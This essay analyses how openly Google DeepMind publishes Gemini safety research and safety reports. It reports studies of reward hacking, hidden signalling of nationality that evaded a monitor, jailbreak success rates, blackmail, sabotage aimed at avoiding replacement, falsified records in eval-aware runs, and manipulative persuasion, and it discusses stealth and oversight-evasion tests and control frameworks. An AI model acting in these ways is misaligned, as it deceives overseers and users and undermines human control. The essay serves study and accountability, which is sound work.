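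Gemini behaved much as this predicts. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, and its measured reward rose while its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The result held over ten training runs with each method.

A second experiment had Gemini summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to signal nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. The monitor didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA didn't do it. But when the researchers based the overseer's approval on the decisions that another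 copy of the model actually made, the hidden signals came back, so the approval has to come before the outcome.

MONA's drawback is that a model can't learn a brilliant strategy if its overseer fails to appreciate it. It also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for today's systems and preferred better monitoring, so a competitor would have gained little from reading about it in January 2025, even though the paper describes the experiments in detail. The hacks are also weak evidence about the Gemini that people use, because the researchers built the tasks to encourage them and told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training could improve it.

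### Consistency training and debate

Consistency training is closer to being ready for Google to use. A model may refuse a dangerous request but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play, or answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded the model's good answer to the plain prompt and trained the model to give the same answer when the role-play or suggestion was added. They also tried training it to have the same activations in both cases.

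On one set of harmful requests, training on answers cut successful jailbreaks of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous, and the model answered 75.5% of these. After training on activations, it answered 88.3% of them, but 38.1% of jailbreaks still worked on average across two sets of harmful requests. The researchers had expected training on activations to be either impractical or much more effective, and said they were wrong.

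The first figure reflects badly on Gemini, since about two in three of these attacks worked before the extra training. It was probably easier to publish because the researchers had turned off the model's reasoning and were offering a remedy. They used a version of the model dated 20 May 2025 and the paper came out that October, so no one can have held back the finished work for six months, even though it describes a method that any competitor could copy.

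ASAT's theoretical work on debate raises fewer commercial questions. One debater defends an answer and the other looks for flaws, until a human has to judge only a small disputed point. A dishonest debater can undermine this process by splitting an easy question into claims so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one, even though it knows there must be one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent assigns each claim a probability. The first debater must then pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. A debater that has made its own claims impossible to check can't do this reliably, so on average it loses. But correct arguments can also lose if they depend on very small differences in probability.

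The paper contains proofs and no experiments, and ASAT's recent experiments on debate were still unpublished in July 2026. Its history is still a good argument for publishing early, because three academics at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the first version. They are co-authors of the corrected version, dated July 2026.

### The posts on how Google trains Gemini

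In mid-2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published three informal posts about Gemini's post-training. They come closer than any of the papers above to describing how Google trains its commercial models.

A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and then reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only been through pretraining and Google's own SFT.

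The comparison covered harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, ethical dilemmas, and a programming task in which the model could cheat. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from free-tier users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers. To the team's surprise, the SFT-only models and the finished ones behaved very similarly. The team concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene if Google wants to change how Gemini behaves.

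A reader asked how much of the effect came from SFT and how much from pretraining. The experiment can't separate the two, because it didn't include a model without SFT. It shows only that the later stages changed little on these tests. Another reader suggested that Google might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, which would also fit the results. The team warned against applying the results to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

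Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* explains why deleting the SFT examples that show a bad behavior often doesn't stop Gemini from learning it. The team studied three faults in Gemini 3 Flash. The model blackmailed people in a "highly contrived" test, doubted that the year was really 2026, and expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.

The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The blackmail and the confusion about dates persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from two Chinese models. Gemini 3 Flash had apparently learned both faults from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

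About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts made almost no difference to the confusion, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed it. The same was true of role-play and blackmail. When the bad examples are deleted, the model seems to learn the same behavior from similar ones, whereas training on good examples gives it a different behavior to learn. The team could not say exactly which examples were responsible.

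The third post, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, describes an attempt to teach Gemini good principles. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented documents that described Gemini as having certain virtues, and then on example conversations that displayed them. Training on the conversations worked, even in situations quite unlike the examples. The documents were much harder to use. For weeks, training on them damaged the model's other abilities, and at first Gemini learned to list the virtues without acting on them.

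Small patterns in the data also caused problems. Examples meant to teach Gemini to question vague requests led it to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?". The team built a tool to find such patterns before training, and recommended mixing in ordinary SFT data to protect the model's other skills.

### What Google disclosed and what it left out

The work that uses Gemini is open about experiments and much less so about the product.

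| Work | Details it gives | Details it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Tasks, reward rules and training method for the experiments | How Google trains the Gemini it releases |
| Consistency training | Optimiser, batch sizes, which parts of the model it changed, 830 to 1,330 jailbreak examples | Whether Google adopted the method |
| Post on SFT | Which stages of training were compared, and on what tests | The SFT data, its quantity, the training settings and the size of the models |
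| Post on filters | Three faults, the source of the substitute prompts, how many prompts each filter caught | The contents of Gemini's own SFT data |
| Post on synthetic documents | Failed attempts and practical advice | Actual coding scores, which it gives only relative to a baseline |

One explanation is that reviewers let safety researchers reveal things that other researchers couldn't. The posts reveal more than Google's usual documents. The model card for Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* covers the post-training data in one sentence, which mentions instructions paired with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. It gives no information about which stage of training shapes the model's behaviour.

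The post on filters is the best evidence for this explanation. It is useful to rivals and unflattering to Gemini, and it describes the three faults as ones that "other models do not" have. Besides the two Chinese models, the team ran the same tests on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The *Financial Times* had reported a year earlier that DeepMind stopped research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. By June 2026, DeepMind researchers had published at least one such comparison, though it concerned odd habits and a contrived test, and didn't include the rivals' best models.

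The post also can't have been delayed for long, because it appeared on 14 June and adapts a test of negative emotion that other researchers published in March 2026. So the embargo on strategic papers either didn't apply to this post or was shorter than six months.

The other explanation, that the posts passed because someone had removed the sensitive parts, accounts better for the gaps. The posts leave out what is in the SFT data, how much of it there is and what settings Google uses, all of which a competitor trying to copy Gemini would want to know. Another reader of the SFT post asked whether the team had used exactly the same data and settings as the finished Gemini. This matters for judging the experiment, but the post doesn't include this information. Without the data, outsiders can't repeat the central comparison.

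But a missing detail doesn't prove that a reviewer removed it. The authors may have left it out because they knew it was secret or an informal post didn't seem to need it. Relative scores are also a natural way to show whether training has damaged a model. Only the drafts and the reviewers' comments could show who decided to leave the detail out.

The posts may also have been less valuable to rivals than their subject suggests. Google's work on synthetic documents adapted methods that others had already published, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies a similar topic. A reviewer applying the ordinary rules could have decided that it was safe to share general lessons about training but not the recipe.

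That seems the most likely explanation for the gaps in technical detail, since it doesn't assume a special rule for safety work. It explains the frankness about Gemini's faults less well. The purpose of the research probably contributed to that frankness, because researchers can't write about fixing blackmail without admitting that the model blackmails. It would be useful to compare posts from Google's other teams about faults in Gemini 3 unrelated to safety, such as poor coding. If Google published those as readily, safety researchers would have no special freedom to report bad news.

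## Papers on dangerous capabilities and sabotage tests

Regulators would worry far more about a finding that Gemini could help someone write malware, or that it sometimes undermines the people overseeing it, than about its confusion over dates. Publishing the malware finding might also help people write malware. If Google reviews safety papers more closely than other research, it probably does so for papers on these topics, but these are also the papers where a reviewer's caution is most likely to be justified.

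Some of these papers measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it (capability), and others measure what it tends to do without being asked (propensity). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early argument for capability tests, warned that developers could unintentionally give a model dangerous skills, such as deception or weapons design, since new abilities often surprise them.

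### The first capability papers

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, tested Gemini 1.0 models. It came out in March 2024, about three months after Google announced them. The researchers measured persuasion and deception in conversations with people. They tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. They also tested whether a model could acquire money and computers or copy itself without human help, and whether it could work out facts about itself and use them. They found no strong dangerous capabilities, but some early warning signs.

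Shah told 80,000 Hours that this was one of the first leading papers on such tests, and he thought Google had published more papers about its evaluations than most other companies. A reviewer would have found this paper easy to approve because its results were reassuring and Gemini 1.0 was too weak for an attacker to learn much from them.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) deals with scheming, in which an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend and hides them. Five of its tests measure stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Another eleven measure situational awareness, or how well a model can reason about itself and the system it runs in. None of the models tested reached a worrying level on either.

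Shah and Farquhar say the tests show what a model could do if nobody were monitoring it, and whether it could get past a monitor while doing something that takes difficult reasoning. A model that fails both kinds of test probably can't scheme effectively, whatever its goals, but this argument stops working once models start passing. Google has since added a "tracked" threshold for these abilities to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that tracked levels are for harm that is significant but not severe, and that they call for a proportionate response.

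Shah spoke of the stealth paper as already published when Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025. Google had used the tests to assess Gemini 3 Pro that November, so outsiders could read how the tests worked at most a few weeks after the assessment.

### Cyberattacks

A separate team developed Google's later cyber tests. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argued that a high score on a hacking puzzle doesn't help defenders decide what to do. An attack goes through several stages, from studying the target to stealing or destroying its data, and some stages take much more time and skill than others. The main danger, in their view, is that AI will let attackers complete these harder stages with little time or skill.

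To find those stages, the team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, including attempts by government-backed groups to use Gemini. It chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and used records of past breaches and expert opinion to estimate where attackers struggle most. It then selected 50 capture-the-flag challenges that tested the skills needed at those points.

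The team ran an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on all 50 challenges. The model had 30 turns per challenge and could enter one command per turn.

| Difficulty | What the challenge requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Using a common weakness in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Combining several steps | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and difficult programming | 1 of 12 |

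Gemini succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (6.25%). It often got the syntax of a command slightly wrong or kept trying small variations on a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that Gemini couldn't yet give attackers a breakthrough, though AI could already help them work faster and on a larger scale.

The 30-turn limit may have hidden some ability, and Flash models are the faster, cheaper members of the Gemini family. The conclusion was also soon out of date. By November 2025, Google was reporting that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 challenges in one of its cyber tests.

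Google released the experimental Flash model in December 2024 and the paper appeared in March 2025, so nobody can have held the finished work for six months. The paper doesn't give the date Google first used these tests to make a decision about a model, so the lag between use and publication could be longer than three months.

The paper is fairly candid, since it lists ways hackers had tried to use Google's own product. But Google's security staff had already published an account of that misuse, and the verdict on Gemini was favourable. It would be more informative to see how Google handled a similar paper in which the model solved most of the hard challenges.

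### Harmful manipulation

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the severe risks its safety framework covers. Two months later, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) included the first results of tests for this risk. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reported the full study in March 2026.

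The study combined nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person first rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to persuade them. The instructions also required manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of these conversations and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information in the other half.

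Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign group. The groups, investments and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

Gemini was much more persuasive than the cards about investments, somewhat more persuasive about policy, and least persuasive about health. On one measure in the health experiments, people who talked to Gemini without the manipulative instructions were less likely than people who read the cards to become surer of their opinion. The health cards were presented as reviews by other users, which may have made them unusually convincing. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on Americans alone would be a poor guide to the risk elsewhere.

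Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. But people usually weren't more likely to change their minds when Gemini had been told to use the tactics. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging an opposing group was associated with more.

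Those percentages are rough because the language model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but was right on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is still large enough to trust.

The safety report gave odds ratios without the underlying counts, which the full study includes in its appendices. These ratios compare the odds of changing one's mind in two groups. A ratio of 2 could mean that one person in three changed their mind after talking to Gemini, compared with one in five after reading the cards, or it could mean two people in a hundred compared with one. With the counts, a reader can tell these cases apart.

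In the four months between the report and the paper, Akbulut and colleagues added the counts of manipulative tactics and detailed results by subject and country. Their reference list includes a web page they consulted on 20 March 2026, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced the study on 26 March. The finished paper therefore can't have spent six months under embargo, even though it showed that Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to.

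### Would Gemini sabotage its safeguards?

ASAT published two propensity studies in 2026 on whether Gemini, acting as a coding agent, would sabotage its work or the systems that oversee it.

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) builds on Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI auditor acts out a scenario with the model under test. Petri's auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and sometimes writes the beginning of the model's reasoning. Gram adds an auditor that just runs the scenario and watches. The team wrote 17 scenarios in which sabotage would help Gemini protect itself, gain power or finish its task.

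The team's post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports that Gemini misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and in up to 8% when an auditor tried to provoke it. Gemini 3 models also reasoned about scheming noticeably more than Gemini 2.5 models. The team attributed much of the sabotage to "overeagerness", meaning that Gemini played along with scenarios it took to be fiction, or pursued its goal so hard that it ignored limits the user would have expected it to respect.

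An average over 17 scenarios can hide frequent sabotage in one of them. If Gemini committed sabotage in 40% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 16, the average would be about 2.4%. One of the researchers said in the comments that such averages depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and that it is better to study particular cases.

In one such case, Gemini was summarising a budget that recommended replacing it. It committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after the team removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights. More generally, making the scenarios more realistic and removing the nudges brought the rate close to zero. These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but the same researcher argued that a model whose behaviour depends too much on trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, because people won't manage to avoid them all.

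The other study used honeypots, which are opportunities to do something a well-behaved model would have no reason to do. The team gave Gemini real coding tasks from Google's internal alignment research, including work on systems that monitor models like Gemini. The team didn't plant any weaknesses, because the tasks already offered a chance to do damage. The tests ran in an environment separate from Google's working systems.

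None of the three Gemini models in the study schemed when given only the task. When the team added instructions that encouraged the models to think about their situation or pursue goals, scheming was rare and appeared only in Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two of the ten versions of those instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro schemed more often when the team also gave it a hidden goal, which suggests that the tests can detect scheming.

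Shah and Farquhar think the honeypots might catch an early, clumsy schemer but probably wouldn't catch a very competent one. Outside work has also found little evidence of scheming so far. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, a project that Krakovna mentored, made the audits more realistic, ran 160 of them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no egregious scheming. Finding no cases in 160 audits is still compatible with a true rate of almost 2%.

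A reader asked the team whether newer Gemini models reason more about scheming because they are more capable, less well aligned or more willing to role-play. The researcher who replied thought it was a mix of all three, and mentioned "other non-published evidence" that capability wasn't the only cause. So Google has at least one unflattering result about Gemini's alignment that it hasn't published. The evidence may be too preliminary for a paper, and Google probably isn't determined to hide it, since the researcher brought it up.

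### When Gemini recognises a test

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it realises it is in a test. Researchers usually worry that this realisation will make a model behave better.

The interpretability team used three public tests. The first was a set of 40 workplace scenarios in which the model had to choose between doing its job and acting ethically. In one, it was asked to complete patient records before an audit, although some of the data didn't exist. In the second test, it had to guess a number from unreliable hints, and could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer. In the third, it could blackmail an executive who was about to delete it.

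Gemini acted unethically almost as often in runs where its reasoning clearly treated the situation as artificial as it did across all runs. The kind of artificial situation it described mattered more. It behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a possible trap or safety test, and worse when it treated the task as a puzzle or a part to play in a simulation. In one run, its reasoning identified "a classic AI ethics test", but it still falsified the data and described the puzzle as clever.

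The team didn't show that these beliefs caused the behaviour. Gemini might have decided to cheat first and then found an excuse. The researchers thought this less likely, since the tests scored Gemini on what it did and calling the scenario a puzzle wouldn't help it pass. If they are right, a bad score on an artificial test may exaggerate how badly Gemini would behave in real use. Gemini might also treat a real problem as a puzzle if it looked enough like one.

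Outsiders couldn't have done the main analysis, because it required Gemini's full reasoning text. The team had only reasoning summaries for the two competing models it used for comparison.

### The published results and the refused comparison

Those two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reliably avoided unethical actions in all three tests. Google DeepMind published a comparison in which Gemini behaved worse than its main rivals, and the team said it had chosen these tests because Gemini's results on them were striking.

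This looks very much like the kind of research that DeepMind had stopped, according to one employee quoted by the *Financial Times*. It is stronger evidence against a blanket ban than the post on training filters, which didn't include the rivals' best models. But it doesn't show that the employee was wrong about the earlier paper. The rules may have changed in the year or more between the two papers, or reviewers may have objected to something specific in the earlier one.

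The presentation may also have helped the post get through review. The post uses Claude and GPT as "reference points" and mostly discusses why Gemini's behaviour might be less alarming than it looks. Its title refers to "models", although the team mainly tested Gemini. A paper with the same data titled "Gemini is less ethical than Claude" could have been much harder to get through review. The team may equally have chosen the general title because they had seen similar behaviour in at least one other company's model.

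The comparison also appeared in an informal post. The studies of manipulation, sabotage and cyberattacks give results only for Gemini, so they don't show whether its competitors do better. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the outside research organisation FAR.AI, provides some of that information for persuasion. It examines whether models will try to persuade people of harmful views, and its subtitle is "GPT and Claude Improved, Gemini Worsened".

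The 2026 papers and posts are strong evidence that Google doesn't suppress all bad news about Gemini's safety. They are weaker evidence about how it treats serious bad news, because in each case the researchers could offer a fairly mild explanation, such as role-play, overeagerness or a mistaken belief about a puzzle. Nobody outside Google knows how it would handle a paper in which Gemini sabotaged a real safeguard without being prompted to and the researchers had no such explanation.

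### Why some details should stay private

A good test of a model's weapons knowledge concentrates on the steps where an amateur would get stuck. An amateur who read the questions would learn which steps those are, and the correct answers would help with them. Even a list of the questions Gemini got right could show someone which parts of the work to give to an AI.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this by testing related knowledge that is fairly harmless. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) used a public set of chemistry questions designed this way. Models hardly ever refused the multiple-choice version, so the researchers could estimate what the models knew despite their safety training. This estimate was only a minimum, because companies don't give outsiders the versions of their models without safeguards.

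Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models. If a model can solve 11 of 50 challenges and its successor has memorised published solutions to 20 of the others, the successor will score 31 even if it is no more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided this problem by using challenges from a private collection owned by Pattern Labs, a security company.

A leaked capability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. A leaked sabotage test could be worse, because a model that recognises the scenario may behave well only during the test. Shah told 80,000 Hours that researchers had largely changed their minds about training models on alignment research. Two or three years earlier, many wanted to do it so that the models could help with that research. Now they would prefer to filter it out, partly so that a misaligned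 model doesn't learn in detail how its developers plan to control it.

The honeypot tests are also harder to share because they use Google's private code. A version built from public code would be easier for outsiders to check, but it would probably be less realistic and easier for Gemini to recognise as a test. The team cited its use of real internal code as one reason its models seemed less suspicious than those in a similar study by the UK AI Security Institute.

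These are good reasons to withhold questions, answers and code, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of questions, how Google graded the answers or whether the model crossed a threshold. Google's researchers already publish a good deal when they think it is safe. For example, Akbulut and colleagues published the wording of their persuasive cards, and the post on test awareness includes the full instructions for its AI judges.

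### The lag between using a test and publishing it

Shah attributes the lag to the work of making a usable test stable enough to write up. That work can continue after publication. Akbulut and colleagues corrected some of their published results when they discovered an error in how they had filtered the data.

Shah gave the example of a second cyber test. Google had used it to rule out a dangerous level of ability in Gemini 3 Pro but hadn't published the scores. The team still planned to add challenges and make the test more robust. If the team had published the scores, he said, it would have had to explain in the next report why the new scores weren't comparable.

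The dates of the published papers give some idea of how long this takes.

| Test | Model and date | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | March 2024 |
| Cyberattack challenges | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | March 2025 |
| Harmful manipulation | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | March 2026 |
| Second cyber test | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | None in ASAT's July 2026 summary |
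| Latest weapons tests | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | None in ASAT's July 2026 summary |

The first three papers came out three or four months after the model's release or the first reported results. That range doesn't establish the usual lag, because it leaves out the tests that still had no paper. The last two tests had already gone eight months without one.

Wiblin told Shah that a cynic would find it "awfully convenient" that a test is good enough to show that a model is safe but not good enough for the company to publish the details. Shah replied that the details would be useful only if presented with the rigour of an academic paper, and often not even then.

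His position has a better defence than the one he gave. Suppose Google would start to worry if a model solved 80% of a test, and Gemini solves about 20%. An error of 15 percentage points wouldn't affect the decision to release it, but it would make the score almost useless for judging whether the next model, at 30%, had really improved. Google sets its thresholds with a safety margin, as Shah explained elsewhere in the interview, so a rough test can be enough while models are well below them.

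Outsiders can't tell whether this is the reason, because a paper that the team is still working on looks the same to them as one that a reviewer has blocked. Either could stay unpublished for years. Google could make the difference easier to see by listing the tests it uses and the date it started using each one, without revealing any questions. Outsiders could then check whether Google took longer to publish tests with bad results than tests with good ones.

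Shah's explanation will also become less convincing as models improve. If Gemini solved 70% of that test, an error of 15 points could leave it unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold. A test too imprecise to publish would then not be good enough to justify releasing the model.

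## Safety reports issued with Gemini models

Google may use a test for months before a paper describes it, but some results appear sooner in the documents it issues with a new model. Google assesses its strongest models under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), its own rules for detecting and handling severe risks. It has revised these rules three times since 2024, so reports on different Gemini models may be based on different standards.

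### Four versions of the framework

Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Set critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Added misalignment and said more about the safeguards each level calls for |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some internal uses |
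| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added tracked capability levels and recommended stronger security against insiders |

A critical capability level (CCL) is the point at which a model could pose a severe risk unless Google adds safeguards. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policies, lists the four areas in the framework's first version. These areas covered what a model could do, but none was specifically for models that deceive their developers.

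Version 2 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a section on misalignment. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) describes the framework's approach to detecting and monitoring deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Shah and Farquhar consider this the most notable revision and say it made Google the first company to include such a section in a framework of this kind. They regard misalignment as distinct from autonomy and automated AI research, though they accept that there are overlaps.

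*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained the framework's third version, which added manipulation as a risk. Google already reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that had reached a relevant CCL. It now planned to do the same before widely using a model inside the company if that model could greatly speed up AI research, because a misaligned model could do more damage with access to Google's code than as a public chatbot.

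Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels for weapons and for misalignment. A model reaches the misalignment level when it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then reassess the risk periodically, including from internal use, and add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable.

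This change could give misalignment either more or less weight. Version 2 had set critical levels for deceptive reasoning, but on an exploratory basis. The new level has a regular process, but it belongs to the less severe category, so reaching it doesn't require a safety case. Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. Studies of whether Gemini sabotages its work could therefore help Google decide whether to release a model, which makes it more important for outsiders to see them.

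In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind "recommends" that the whole industry adopt a higher security standard for misuse risks. It reserves the right to adjust the standard, for example if similar models from other companies have weaker security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, puts this more strongly and describes Google as committing to the standard.

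### From a test score to a launch

Google first runs what it calls early warning evaluations, which include tests like those on hacking and manipulation. It sets an alert threshold below each CCL, so a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. When a model triggers an alert, Google studies how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. If the model has reached the CCL, staff write a safety case, and a governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

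Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 70 of 100 tasks, and Google sets the alert at 50. A model that completes 45 needs no special response. If its successor completes 20 more tasks by Google's next full assessment, it will still be below the danger point, but 30 more would put it above.

Shah relies on this kind of margin when he argues against requiring every capability test before every launch. He told 80,000 Hours that companies want to launch quickly, so such a requirement encourages them to build tests that are fast to run instead of good. He thinks capabilities improve smoothly enough that testing the previous model, or one from a month earlier, is sufficient. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, because a small change in post-training can alter it considerably. Google does test for some present-day harms before launch, such as a model helping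 to write a suicide note.

The argument is sound as long as the margin is larger than the improvement between tests. Outsiders can check this only if Google publishes the threshold and the score, or at least the distance between them.

If a model triggers an alert but Google considers the model far from the CCL, the response plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but a company under pressure to launch could also use it to dismiss the alert.

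Google may also take other companies' models into account. If a competitor sells an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

In the framework, Google DeepMind doesn't name the body that makes the final decision. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. It also says that an AGI Futures Council advises on longer-term risks, and that the council is made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Neither description shows how the forum handles disagreement, so outsiders can't tell how often it overrules the safety staff.

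### What the framework promises to disclose

Version 3.1 doesn't promise a public safety report for each model. Google says only that it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information may include test results and planned safeguards, subject to confidentiality. Google may also consider telling other outside organisations.

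This clause no longer applies if Google decides that its safeguards have dealt with a danger, even though that may be the decision outsiders most want to check. It also doesn't cover a model just below a CCL. The detailed reports Google has published since late 2025 therefore go further than its framework requires.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro delay

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, with no model card. It did not publish a detailed account of the model's safety until well after the release.

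| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model | 0 |
| 16 April | Google published a six-page model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google published a more detailed card | 34 |
| 17 June | Google made the model generally available and issued a technical report | 84 |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians | 157 |

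Tulsee Doshi, a product leader for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that there was no model card yet because the release was experimental. Google said it had already tested the model and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) likewise scheduled the fuller report for after general availability, with one report per model family.

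The word "experimental" described Google's plans for the product more accurately than the public's exposure to it. A dangerous model is no less dangerous because its maker may still change it. A company could also keep a model in preview for months, postponing the report for as long as it liked.

In the June technical report, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the CCL itself. Google thought a later version might reach the CCL within months and had begun to prepare.

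The parliamentarians' letter, which PauseAI UK organised and TIME reported, accused Google of breaking voluntary commitments it had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other companies had agreed there to assess severe risks and be open about how they did so. The letter's signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, called the release a dangerous precedent and asked Hassabis to clarify Google's position.

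Google answered that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined its models, including Gemini 2.5. This reply was mostly about testing, though the parliamentarians had complained about when Google published. Both sides could be right, because the Seoul text set no deadline for publication. The commitment was hard to break and of limited use to anyone trying to enforce it, both because it lacked a deadline and because it let companies withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society.

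Google seems to have launched the model before its documentation was ready. The delay had little to do with the embargo on strategic papers, which the *Financial Times* reported a week after the release. The embargo lasts six months, whereas Google held the card back for weeks and attributed the delay to the product's status.

Once published, Google's safety information compared reasonably well with that of other companies. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, and found no such reporting from DeepSeek on its R1 model.

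### The Gemini 3 Pro report

For its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google issued a separate frontier safety report in November 2025, along with a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more information about training data and intended uses than earlier cards gave. Its introduction no longer has the sentence about one technical report per model family.

Google describes the frontier safety report as a record of how the company tested the model against its thresholds and why it "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". The report covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and includes an exploratory section on misalignment. Google also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others.

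Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, still found important gaps. He objected to how Google reported on manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Shah discussed many of the same issues in his interview with Wiblin.

Google gave odds ratios for its manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro, but not absolute counts. Shah expected the team that ran the tests to publish a paper, and it did so four months later, with the counts included. They were not available to anyone deciding in November whether to worry about the model.

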